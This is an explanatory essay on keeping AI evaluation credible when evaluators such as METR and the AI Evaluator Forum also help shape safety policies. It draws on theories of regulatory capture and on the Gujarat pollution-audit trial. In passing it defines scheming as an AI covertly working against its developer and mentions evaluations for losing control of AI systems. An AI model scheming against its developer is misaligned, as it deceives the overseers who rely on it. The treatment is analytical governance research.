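# Keeping AI evaluation credible when evaluators also help set the rules

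## Who evaluates AI systems and who writes the rules

An AI evaluation is a test, or set of tests, to find out what an AI system can do and what harm it could cause. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines it as empirical assessment meant to establish a system's "safety properties, capabilities and risks". The developer, the company that builds and trains the system, usually tests it first. Third-party evaluators, organisations other than the developer and its customers, may then run their own tests or review the developer's safety claims.

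AI developers have published policies that tie their safeguards to test results, European Union law requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and several governments have founded institutes to improve evaluation methods. Few people have the skills for this work, and many of those who do have also helped decide which tests matter and what should happen after a bad result. Some used to work for the developers they now evaluate.

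### From a question to a claim about risk

METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems, assessed how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research and development. The assessment took place before the model's release. This ability matters because a system that speeds up the building of its successors could advance faster than the safeguards around it. Anthropic supplied most of the evidence: scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule), answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of staff. METR also had ten business days of remote access to the model, with its reasoning visible, and ran a few tests itself. One required an AI agent to carry out open-ended research and write a report, and another was a cut-down version of a public competition in training a small language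 model quickly. METR then drafted a passage for the system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model. Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the passage, and METR signed off on the final wording.

A benchmark score records how a model did on certain tasks under certain conditions, which is why the grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses the word "evaluation" for the whole measuring process, including test conditions and grading. To conclude from a score that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, somebody has to argue that the tasks resemble the dangerous activity, that the testers drew out everything the model could do, and that the safeguards would hold. Any of these claims can be wrong. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, notes that a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure the ability to make a biological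 weapon, or only a grasp of general microbiology. The degree to which a test supports the claim that people make from its result is usually called method validity.

Competent people with the same material can disagree at this last stage. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

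Developers are the first to use such findings. In the usual procedure, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, a company's own team checks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with weapons development. If it has, the company must add safeguards, test them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before training the model further or releasing it. Governments and businesses are the next users. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, expects both to need skilled evaluators when they decide how to adopt AI (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026).

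### Three jobs

Regulating AI through testing requires people to design a test, run it on a company's system, and write the requirement that the company pass it. Test designers need to understand a feared harm well enough to work out which model behaviour would indicate it. Those who run the test need access to the model, computing power, and skill at getting the model to show its full ability. Those who write the requirement decide how much risk the public should bear, and skill in testing gives no one special authority to make that decision.

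Different people can design AI tests and run them. In a 2025 joint exercise among government institutes, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models. More often the same people do both, partly for good technical reasons. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out that interpreting a result accurately can require close knowledge of how the test was developed, and that some methods have to be worked out by trial and error on the model being tested. These reasons explain why test designers run their own tests, but not why they should also write the requirement.

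METR contributed to all three. In 2023, under its earlier name of ARC Evals, it set out an idea that became the template for the industry's safety policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue. METR says it "prototyped" the approach and that many developers have since adopted policies based on it. It has also written sample frameworks and offers to support companies working on their own, but each company wrote and adopted its own text.

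METR also has a paid contract, which provides a small part of its income, to advise the European AI Office on methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. The Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. METR's *Updates* include its comments on draft guidance and proposed reporting rules from several US agencies, alongside its evaluations of particular models.

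This was deliberate. The 2023 proposal presented company policies as practice for later regulation, and METR expected that the people who had put them into effect would become "immensely valuable resources" for whoever wrote the broader rules. For example, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite of the company's policy recalls, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, having developed and pitched the basic idea with METR in 2023, before joining Anthropic full-time in January 2025. The rewritten policy includes published risk reports and a move toward outside review, and METR is one of the reviewers. METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the early warning threshold is some evidence that its reviewers do not approve the reports automatically. Still, they are judging a company's performance under a scheme that their own organisation helped design, so they would have reason to hope it succeeds.

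The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, is a second case. Its founder and chair is Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigates incidents and builds tools for studying how AI agents behave. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard on independence, access and transparency for third-party evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) names Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi among the standard's authors. All three also signed the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that lists their employers as Transluce, METR and SecureBio, a group that works on biological risk. The letter also cites early adoption of AEF-1, with links to the same three organisations. Evaluators thus wrote the test of their own independence and now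 report their own results on it. Professions often begin this way, but any gap in such a standard may be one that its authors found convenient, and outsiders cannot easily tell.

Developers combine evaluation and rule-writing more thoroughly than any evaluator does. They devise tests, run them on their own models and choose the thresholds in their own policies. Through the Frontier Model Forum, they also work to establish best practices for the industry. When they bring in outside evaluators, they generally choose them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says safety claims rest "entirely" on evaluations by companies or by vendors the companies select. This is a slight overstatement, because governments also conduct tests.

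Public bodies, too, can have a role in both evaluation and rule-setting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests advanced models, and UK AISI (2026) reports that the international network has completed its first best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It tests models and drafts voluntary guidance. The European AI Office has the strongest powers of the three because the AI Act allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the safety chapter of the code of practice that spells out developers' duties under the Act. In the statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety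 & Security Chapter*, these experts say they have experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

Apollo Research specialises in evaluating AI models for scheming, which means covertly working against their developer in pursuit of goals that nobody intended. It too proposes rules for its own work. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out how evaluators who work inside a developer should design their assessments.

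### Why the expertise sits with developers

Barring anyone with an industry past from judging the industry would be a simple remedy, but it would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Thurnherr and colleagues write that testing whether a model would help a novice to engineer a dangerous pathogen may require expert questions, practised prompting, ways around the model's safeguards and perhaps classified data. They add that much of the necessary expertise and data lies in the private sector. Developers' staff work with the newest models before anyone else sees them, and they know from experience how a test can mislead. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and a heading in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) lists "finding enough qualified auditors" among the tasks ahead. A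 strict ban would keep the institute's founder, a former head of policy at OpenAI, from auditing the field he knows best.

Some of this argument comes from people who benefit from it. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that developers' employees are well placed to evaluate models. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, judged in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that companies' internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones, citing comments from one software company and from trade groups including the US Chamber of Commerce. The more detached literature also comes from a small circle. Robert Trager of Oxford co-wrote the Thurnherr and Adan papers and signed the Forum's letter, and Seth Donoughe co-wrote the Thurnherr paper and AEF-1.

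The main argument still holds after this discount, because it does not depend on anyone's good faith. An evaluator who has never worked with a frontier model must rely on the developer to explain how the model behaves and which tests are informative. This dependence is harder for readers of the evaluator's report to notice than a past job listed on a CV. The argument is a reason to let former employees into the field, but it does not settle whether they should assess a company they worked for last year. Thurnherr and colleagues note that public and private bodies can build up expertise over time if they have the money, so the shortage need not be permanent.

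Access is a separate problem that hiring cannot solve, because even a perfectly disinterested evaluator needs the developer to provide it. Adan and colleagues observe that the developers under evaluation, or institutions in a few rich countries, control most of the resources an evaluation needs, including computing power and the models themselves. In the twelve African projects they studied, evaluators who designed a test without controlling those resources were only partially independent at best.

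### Capture, conflicts of interest and legitimacy

Critics of these arrangements tend to use three charges interchangeably. One is capture, which happens when an industry steers a rule or an overseer away from the public interest and towards the industry's own interests. Suppose a regulator plans to require extra safeguards for any model that does well on a certain biology test, and developers' lobbyists persuade it to set the threshold so high that no planned model will reach it. The regulator has been captured on that point, even if the testers then do their work honestly.

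A conflict of interest exists when a second interest, such as money or a future job, could sway a professional judgement, whether or not it does. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critique of AEF-1, gives an example from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR disclosed that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

A body has legitimacy when the people affected accept its right to judge, whether or not its judgements are correct. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing evaluation groups as too closely tied to the top AI companies. People who think so may reject a sound evaluation without finding any mistake in it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that nobody can simply declare themselves independent, and notes that METR asks itself whether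 a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published the full details of its staff's conflicts of interest.

Doing two of the three jobs at once is not in itself any of these things. METR's work on company policies would count as capture only if developers had used it to bend the rules in their favor, and showing this would take evidence about what happened to the rules. But the overlap raises four practical questions. How can rule-makers use what developers know without letting developers steer the rules? Which ties should disqualify an evaluator from a case, and which need only be disclosed? How should disagreements be settled when competent evaluators choose different methods and get different answers? And what would persuade people who distrust the developers or the evaluators to accept a finding they dislike?

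AI evaluation has only a few years of its own history, too little to answer these questions. Drug regulation, chemical regulation and climate science have faced the same difficulties for decades, and each provides evidence the others lack. Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, and regulators take advice from doctors whom those companies have also paid. There have been enough trials and advisory votes for researchers to measure whether these payments correlate with the trials' conclusions and the advisers' votes. Chemical manufacturers supply much of the safety evidence on their products, and long disputes over which laboratory methods should count have left detailed case histories. Climate science has no single product to approve, but it offers the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has had to remain acceptable to governments with opposed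 interests while its scientists assess research that includes their own.

The comparisons should be a safer guide to how money and career prospects affect expert judgement than to which AI tests to trust. Developers may replace an AI model within months, while an approved drug remains the same molecule for years. The most serious claims about AI also concern events that have never happened, so evaluators cannot count them the way researchers count deaths in a drug trial.

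## Theories of regulatory science and of capture

Long before AI evaluators, nuclear engineers had to estimate the odds of disasters that had never happened. *Science and Trans-Science* (Weinberg, 1972) gives the example of a catastrophic reactor accident with an estimated chance of one in ten million per reactor per year. Engineers reach such a figure by tracing how components could fail and combining the known failure rates. They cannot prove that they have thought of every kind of failure. They also cannot check the figure against experience, because a thousand reactors would have to run for ten thousand years to produce one accident on average.

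Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist, used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in scientific language but that science cannot answer. One of his main examples was the effect of weak radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays doubled the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies accepted at the time, would raise the rate by half a per cent. Confirming this directly would take about eight billion mice at the 95% confidence level, and 195 million even at 60%. A regulator who needs to set a limit this year therefore has to make an assumption about the effect of doses too low to test.

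A letter to the journal that published Weinberg's article, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. AI evaluation raises both kinds. Trials with human volunteers could reduce the uncertainty about what a high score on a pathogen test means. The chance that a future system will cause a catastrophe is more like the chance of the reactor accident, because evaluators can list the routes to disaster and estimate the probability of each, but they cannot show that the list is complete.

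Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to say where their science ended, and he noticed that they seldom did. In a bitter dispute over low-level radiation, neither side was quite willing to admit that the question was unresolvable. He advised using ordinary scientific methods to settle whatever they could, then arguing the rest before a board where opposing experts could be cross-examined. He would leave pure questions of value to politics.

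### Negotiating what counts as proof

This advice assumes that somebody can tell where science ends and policy begins. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, disputed that in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she summarises her argument that the boundary between science and policy does not exist in advance, and that advisers and officials create it as they work together. She used the term "regulatory science" for research and testing done to support a rule or an official decision, usually under deadlines and with incomplete evidence.

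*Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) compares regulatory science with academic research. University scientists can usually wait for better data, and they publish their results for their peers to judge. Regulatory science comes largely from government and industry, often stays unpublished, and has to meet legal deadlines. Scientists judge it, but so do courts, legislators and the press. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, done quickly and mostly on the developer's evidence, had several of these features.

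The standards of proof are also less settled. Important studies often don't fit within one discipline, and molecular biologists, toxicologists and epidemiologists may disagree about what makes an experiment adequately controlled. Some insist on comparing treated animals only with untreated ones from the same experiment, while others also use records from earlier experiments. Academic scientists can leave such differences unresolved for years. But when a product's future depends on the answer, whoever stands to lose has a reason to attack the method, and the method usually has some weakness. Jasanoff concludes that experts settle the standards partly by negotiation.

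People also negotiate over who may take part. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term boundary work for people's efforts to separate science from non-science, often to protect their own authority. Jasanoff describes a clear case at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the late 1970s the agency's scientific advisers found fault with the evidence for a proposed limit on ozone. The EPA then argued that some of the disputed points, such as the meaning of "adverse health effect", were policy matters it could decide without them, and sought advice from a more sympathetic committee. This led to a lawsuit and criticism from scientists. At the next review the agency consulted its advisers at least twice and let them discuss the definition, and they supported its approach.

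The regulation of Alar, a chemical that regulates plant growth, went wrong in a different way. EPA staff concluded that Alar posed a significant cancer risk, but a scientific panel acting more or less as a court rejected all the animal studies behind that conclusion. The agency asked the manufacturer, Uniroyal, for new tests, which apparently confirmed the danger. Environmentalists suspected that industry had captured the panel. One environmental group published its own risk assessment, based partly on the rejected studies. The public believed it, and Uniroyal withdrew the product.

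Jasanoff concludes from these cases and two others that negotiation works better than courtroom-style confrontation, which is nearly the opposite of Weinberg's advice. Four cases are weak evidence for a general rule. She also notes that the EPA had greatly improved its risk assessment methods between the two ozone reviews, so the friendlier procedure may only partly explain the better outcome. In a case about food preservatives, she counts the lack of serious opposition to the decision as a sign of success, but a process that industry had quietly taken over might also meet little opposition.

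Some institutions exist largely to host such negotiations. The political scientist David Guston called them boundary organisations. They include people from both science and politics, employ staff who mediate between them, and answer separately to each side. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is often cited as an example. The sociologist David Demortain has studied the negotiators. In his account, small circles of experts who meet repeatedly on committees write the standards for regulatory tests, and agencies in many countries then adopt them. After that, a critic can dispute a particular result but will find it much harder to dispute the test. AEF-1, the evaluators' standard of independence, came from a circle of this kind.

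### The value judgement in a cut-off

Even a perfectly open committee would have to decide how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot decide this on scientific grounds alone. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so accepting one means judging the evidence strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we would want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

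The point is easy to put into numbers. Suppose an evaluator must either flag an AI system as dangerous or pass it. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, and let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a missed danger 20. Passing the system has an expected cost of 20*p*, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

20*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/21, or about 4.8%.

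If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. In general, if a missed danger is *R* times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(*R* + 1).

Suppose two evaluators study the same results and agree that the probability of danger is 10%. One thinks a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a cut-off of about 4.8%, and flags the system. The other thinks it is five times as bad, which gives a cut-off of about 17%, and passes it. They have no scientific disagreement, and more testing will bring them to the same decision only if it moves their shared estimate below 4.8% or above 17%.

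The calculation assumes that a flag prevents all the harm. If the developer's response would prevent only half, flagging saves 10 units instead of 20 and the cut-off rises to 1/11, or about 9%. Evaluators therefore need to predict how the developer will respond to a bad result, though they seldom control that response.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to others. This is good advice for evaluators who can produce a probability, since it leaves the largest value judgement to people with the authority to make it, but evaluators still have to make smaller ones. Heather Douglas showed in 2000 how such judgements enter at earlier stages, using dioxin studies in which pathologists disagreed about how many tumours the same slides of rat liver contained. How to classify a borderline slide depends partly on which error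 one would rather make. An AI tester faces similar choices when deciding how many attempts to give a model, or whether to count a dangerous task it nearly completed as a success.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing cut-offs for the misuse of AI on expected harm, which is the probability of damage multiplied by its size. The paper separates inputs that rest on outside data from those that are still assumptions, so readers can see where judgement came in, but somebody still has to decide how much expected harm is acceptable. For AI systems that automate AI research, the paper proposes a threshold based on how much they speed up progress, and describes it as consistent with thresholds that leading developers had already proposed. This may well be a sensible choice, but the same agreement would be expected if the developers had set the terms of the discussion.

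### What it takes to prove capture

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A few companies with a great deal at stake can organise easily, while the cost to the public is spread so thinly that hardly anyone finds it worth fighting. His examples included state limits on truck weights and occupational licensing. He proposed working out a rule's true purpose from who gained and who lost by it.

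Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that capture cannot be inferred merely from the fact that someone benefits from a regulation. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They also dispute a well-known piece of historical evidence. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission, because it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only that one interested observer expected capture.

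They count a shift towards the industry's interests as capture only if it is consistent or repeated and the industry brought it about on purpose. A person who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

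Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring intent may lead them to miss real cases of capture, but they accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common. In their view, the American case that comes closest to meeting the standard is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control entry into the airline business. Even there, they find the industry's role hard to prove.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Weak capture makes a rule less beneficial but still better for the public than no rule, whereas strong capture means the public would be better served by scrapping or replacing the rule. Capture can also lead to weaker rules or enforcement, which they call corrosive capture, rather than to more regulation, as Stigler expected.

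Their test is especially hard to apply to AI because people disagree about what the public interest requires. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024 and collected 14 goals for regulating general-purpose AI. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using statutes to define the public interest, since elected representatives have voted for them. That works less well where the rules are voluntary company policies and standards that evaluators wrote, because no legislature has stated their purpose.

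Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were worried about its influence. Most feared weak rules, or none, more than rules designed to keep out competitors. Asked how companies exert influence, they mentioned agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, control of information in 9 and the industry's status in 7.

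These figures reflect what well-placed people believed, and the method may have influenced their answers. The researchers showed interviewees a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, and they interviewed nobody who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviews are also almost three years old. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed. Their paper, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describes the influence of AI companies as a growing threat to the rule of law.

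### Shared backgrounds and high status

*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) tries to explain why American bank regulators so often agreed with the banks before the 2008 crash. It argues that regulators can come to favour an industry without bribes, promised jobs or good arguments. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and he attributes it to people's greater readiness to accept views from members of their own group, people they regard as having higher status, and people they will have to deal with again soon.

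Kwak supports each mechanism with experiments. Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. In another study, people offered more money to players labelled as "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. Supermarket cashiers worked faster when productive colleagues sat behind them and could watch, but only if they often shared shifts. None of the subjects was a regulator judging a company, so Kwak is inferring that these results apply to banking policy.

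His evidence from finance is mostly circumstantial, but some of it is telling. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. In 2010, when staff from the new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution, an executive from another office introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. The man belonged to a team that the bank's main regulator kept on the premises, but he replied, "No, I'm one of you." Evaluators embedded in AI developers will be in much the same position as that team.

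According to Kwak, cultural capture is most likely where regulators resemble the people they regulate and know them socially, where the industry has prestige and a purpose that regulators admire, and where the issues are too technical to judge easily on their merits. AI evaluation meets nearly all of these conditions. Many evaluators share developers' stated belief that careful companies can make a dangerous technology safer, and this shared purpose could lead them to trust a developer's account more than an outsider would.

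Cultural capture looks the same as an honest belief. Kwak says that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, and in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) he "completely" concedes that its effect is difficult to identify. Carpenter and Moss would not count cultural capture as capture unless companies deliberately shaped the intellectual climate in ways that benefited them and harmed the public.

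### An agency that guards its reputation

Carpenter has a different explanation for decisions that seem to favour industry. In his book *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of drug regulation at the US Food and Drug Administration, he argues that the agency's power depends on its reputation among doctors, patients, companies and politicians, and that it acts to protect that reputation. If it approves a drug that kills people, the deaths are public and the agency can be blamed, whereas deaths among people waiting for a good drug are harder to see unless patients organise to draw attention to them.

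Large companies can do better than small ones under such an agency even when producers have not captured it. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) shows this in a model of a regulator that must repeatedly choose between approving a product now and waiting to learn more, under political pressure that varies over time. An innocent explanation could be that an agency needs less time to understand a company's application when it has handled many from that company before. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, lists other explanations, including that the interests of the public and the industry sometimes coincide.

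The theory applies easily to AI evaluators, whose influence depends almost entirely on their reputation. It implies that they will be most careful where a mistake would become public, for example in predicting how a model will behave after release, and less careful where nobody could prove them wrong. They would also be slow to admit that a test they designed had failed, which an outsider could mistake for loyalty to a developer.

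### An evaluator who wants to be hired again

Money can be added to this picture with a small model. Suppose that a developer chooses its evaluator and is more likely to hire the same one again after a favourable report. An evaluator who cares only about income will gain from leniency when

(chance of rehire if lenient − chance of rehire if strict) × value of future work > chance of detection × penalty.

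Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator has a 90% chance of being rehired after a lenient report and a 60% chance after a strict one, and that future work is worth $500,000. Leniency then brings an expected gain of 0.3 × $500,000 = $150,000. If the chance of detection is 5% and the penalty is $1 million, the expected penalty is $50,000, which leaves the evaluator with an expected net gain of $100,000 from being lenient.

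With the other numbers fixed, penalties alone would change this only if the fine exceeded $3 million or the chance of detection exceeded 15%. Detection is a weak deterrent when a report concerns a disaster that may never happen, because a lenient verdict will usually look the same as a correct one for years.

Random assignment changes the other side of the inequality, the gain from leniency. If a third party draws evaluators by lot, a strict report no longer reduces an evaluator's chance of future work, so that gain falls to zero. The expected penalty is still $50,000, so a lenient evaluator would expect to lose money. Researchers have tried random assignment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, whom factories had previously chosen and paid. The method works only if developers have no other way to reward a friendly evaluator. They must not control who enters the pool or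 how much work it receives, or be able to offer evaluators a job or early access to the next model.

Repeat business can also distort results even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose 100 evaluators are sincerely lenient and 100 are sincerely strict, and the same rehire rates apply for five rounds. About 59 of the lenient evaluators will still be working for the developer, but only about 8 of the strict ones. Almost nine in ten of those who remain are therefore lenient, although nobody has changed an opinion to please a client and disclosure of financial interests would reveal nothing improper.

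Public bodies that depend on fees can also be tempted to go easy on those who pay them. Kwak reports that the US Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised savings banks, appeared to court fee-paying "customers" by promising lax regulation, and that it let one bank backdate an injection of capital to look healthier than it was. Credit rating agencies face the same temptation because the companies whose bonds they rate pay their fees.

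### Telling capture from honest agreement

An evaluator and a developer who learned their methods from the same few people may agree that a model is safe. Jasanoff would say that both could be honest, since training and institutional background shape how experts read evidence. To test whether something else also influenced their judgment, one has to vary that suspected influence while holding their training constant.

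Researchers can test the influence of money by randomly assigning evaluators with the same training to work with or without the developer having a say in hiring them. If the evaluators reach stricter findings when the developer has no say, their training cannot explain the difference. Another experiment could detect loyalty to a particular company, or admiration for it, by giving reviewers identical evidence and varying only the developer's name. Findings based on honest agreement about methods should stay the same in both experiments. Researchers could test the reputation theory by comparing judgements that the public can check within a year with judgements that nobody will ever check.

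Sympathy for the industry as a whole is hard to deal with, because neither lotteries nor hidden names will remove it. Experts from another field may well disagree with the evaluators, but this shows only that training matters, and the outside experts could be the ones who are wrong. Mistakes that mostly favour the industry are better evidence of sympathy, because a shared but imperfect method should make evaluators too alarmed in some cases and too relaxed in others. Finding such a pattern requires learning the right answers afterwards. This is feasible for predictions about fraud or software flaws, but for catastrophes it runs into Weinberg's problem again.

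The order of events can also help show who influenced whom. METR's 2023 proposal for safety policies came before the developers' own versions, so on that point the influence did not simply run from industry to evaluator. METR's later disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold is harder to interpret. An evaluator interested only in repeat business would have avoided it, but one guarding its reputation might welcome a limited public disagreement with a client.

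The reasoning about inductive risk also applies to the charge of capture, so how much of this evidence one needs depends on what one intends to do with it. Accusing an agency of serving industry, or abolishing it on those grounds, does great harm if the accusation is false, so Carpenter and Moss are right to ask for strong proof. Precautions need much less evidence. Doole, Stephens and Bertram, writing about environmental regulation, treat capture as a risk present throughout a regulatory system, which can justify safeguards before anyone has proved wrongdoing. If leaving a biased evaluator on a case does 20 times as much harm as needlessly removing an honest one, recusal makes sense once the probability of bias passes about 5%. The cut-off should be higher in a field with few qualified people, because removing an honest evaluator does more harm there.

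## Experiments on evaluators and conflicts of interest

Whether an evaluator should recuse themselves over a tie to a company depends on how likely the tie is to bias the result. Past evaluations rarely show this, because the company may have hired an evaluator who is lenient with everyone. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning ties at random. They have done this with working pollution auditors and forensic psychologists, and with laboratory volunteers.

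### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons of the year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send the results to the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit a plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

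In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that the audit system still produced little usable information. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The board thought the reports were too inaccurate to act on and mostly reviewed them as a formality.

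The economists then ran a two-year trial with the board, covering all 473 eligible plants in two regions. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
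- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The auditors whose readings were furthest from the re-checks got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants had no warning that this might happen.

At those plants, auditors had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit. The re-checks found that only 56% were, so auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Many of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of audit readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditors seem to have kept understating pollution,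 because 39% of their soot and dust readings still fell in that range, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore cannot be explained by the lottery bringing in more honest firms.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average levels were 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread around their average.) The fall came mainly from water pollutants and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14.

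Honest audits led mainly the worst polluters to clean up, because those were the plants the board was likely to act against. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

Every plant in the treatment group got all the changes together, so comparing the groups cannot show which changes caused the effect. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to auditors despite the re-checks. Assigning auditors by lottery would also fail if their fees were too low to cover the measurements.

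Reported pollution at the treated plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered. However, the timing was not randomised, and something else may have changed at the new year. The trial is strong evidence for the whole package but offers only weak support for any single part, so a plan to pay AI evaluators from a common fund, without the lottery or the re-checks, could not rely on the Gujarat result.

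### Experts who believe their own biased judgements

A Gujarat auditor who reported a measurement nobody had taken knew it was false, but experts can also drift towards a client's view while trying to be accurate. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and score how dangerous each man was. The experts had just had two days of training in the two scoring tools. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a lawyer talked to them for 15 minutes before they began, telling half that he was with the prosecution and half that he was with the defence.

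One of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, calls for judgements such as whether a person is superficially charming. On the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher, out of 40, than those who thought they were working for the defence. Short (2024), in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*, reports that the significant differences were 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations. The other tool, the Static-99R, is more standardised, and its differences were only 0.14 to 0.42. Short reports that none of these was statistically significant, but one of the four was significant according to a summary reposted by a campaign group, RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013).

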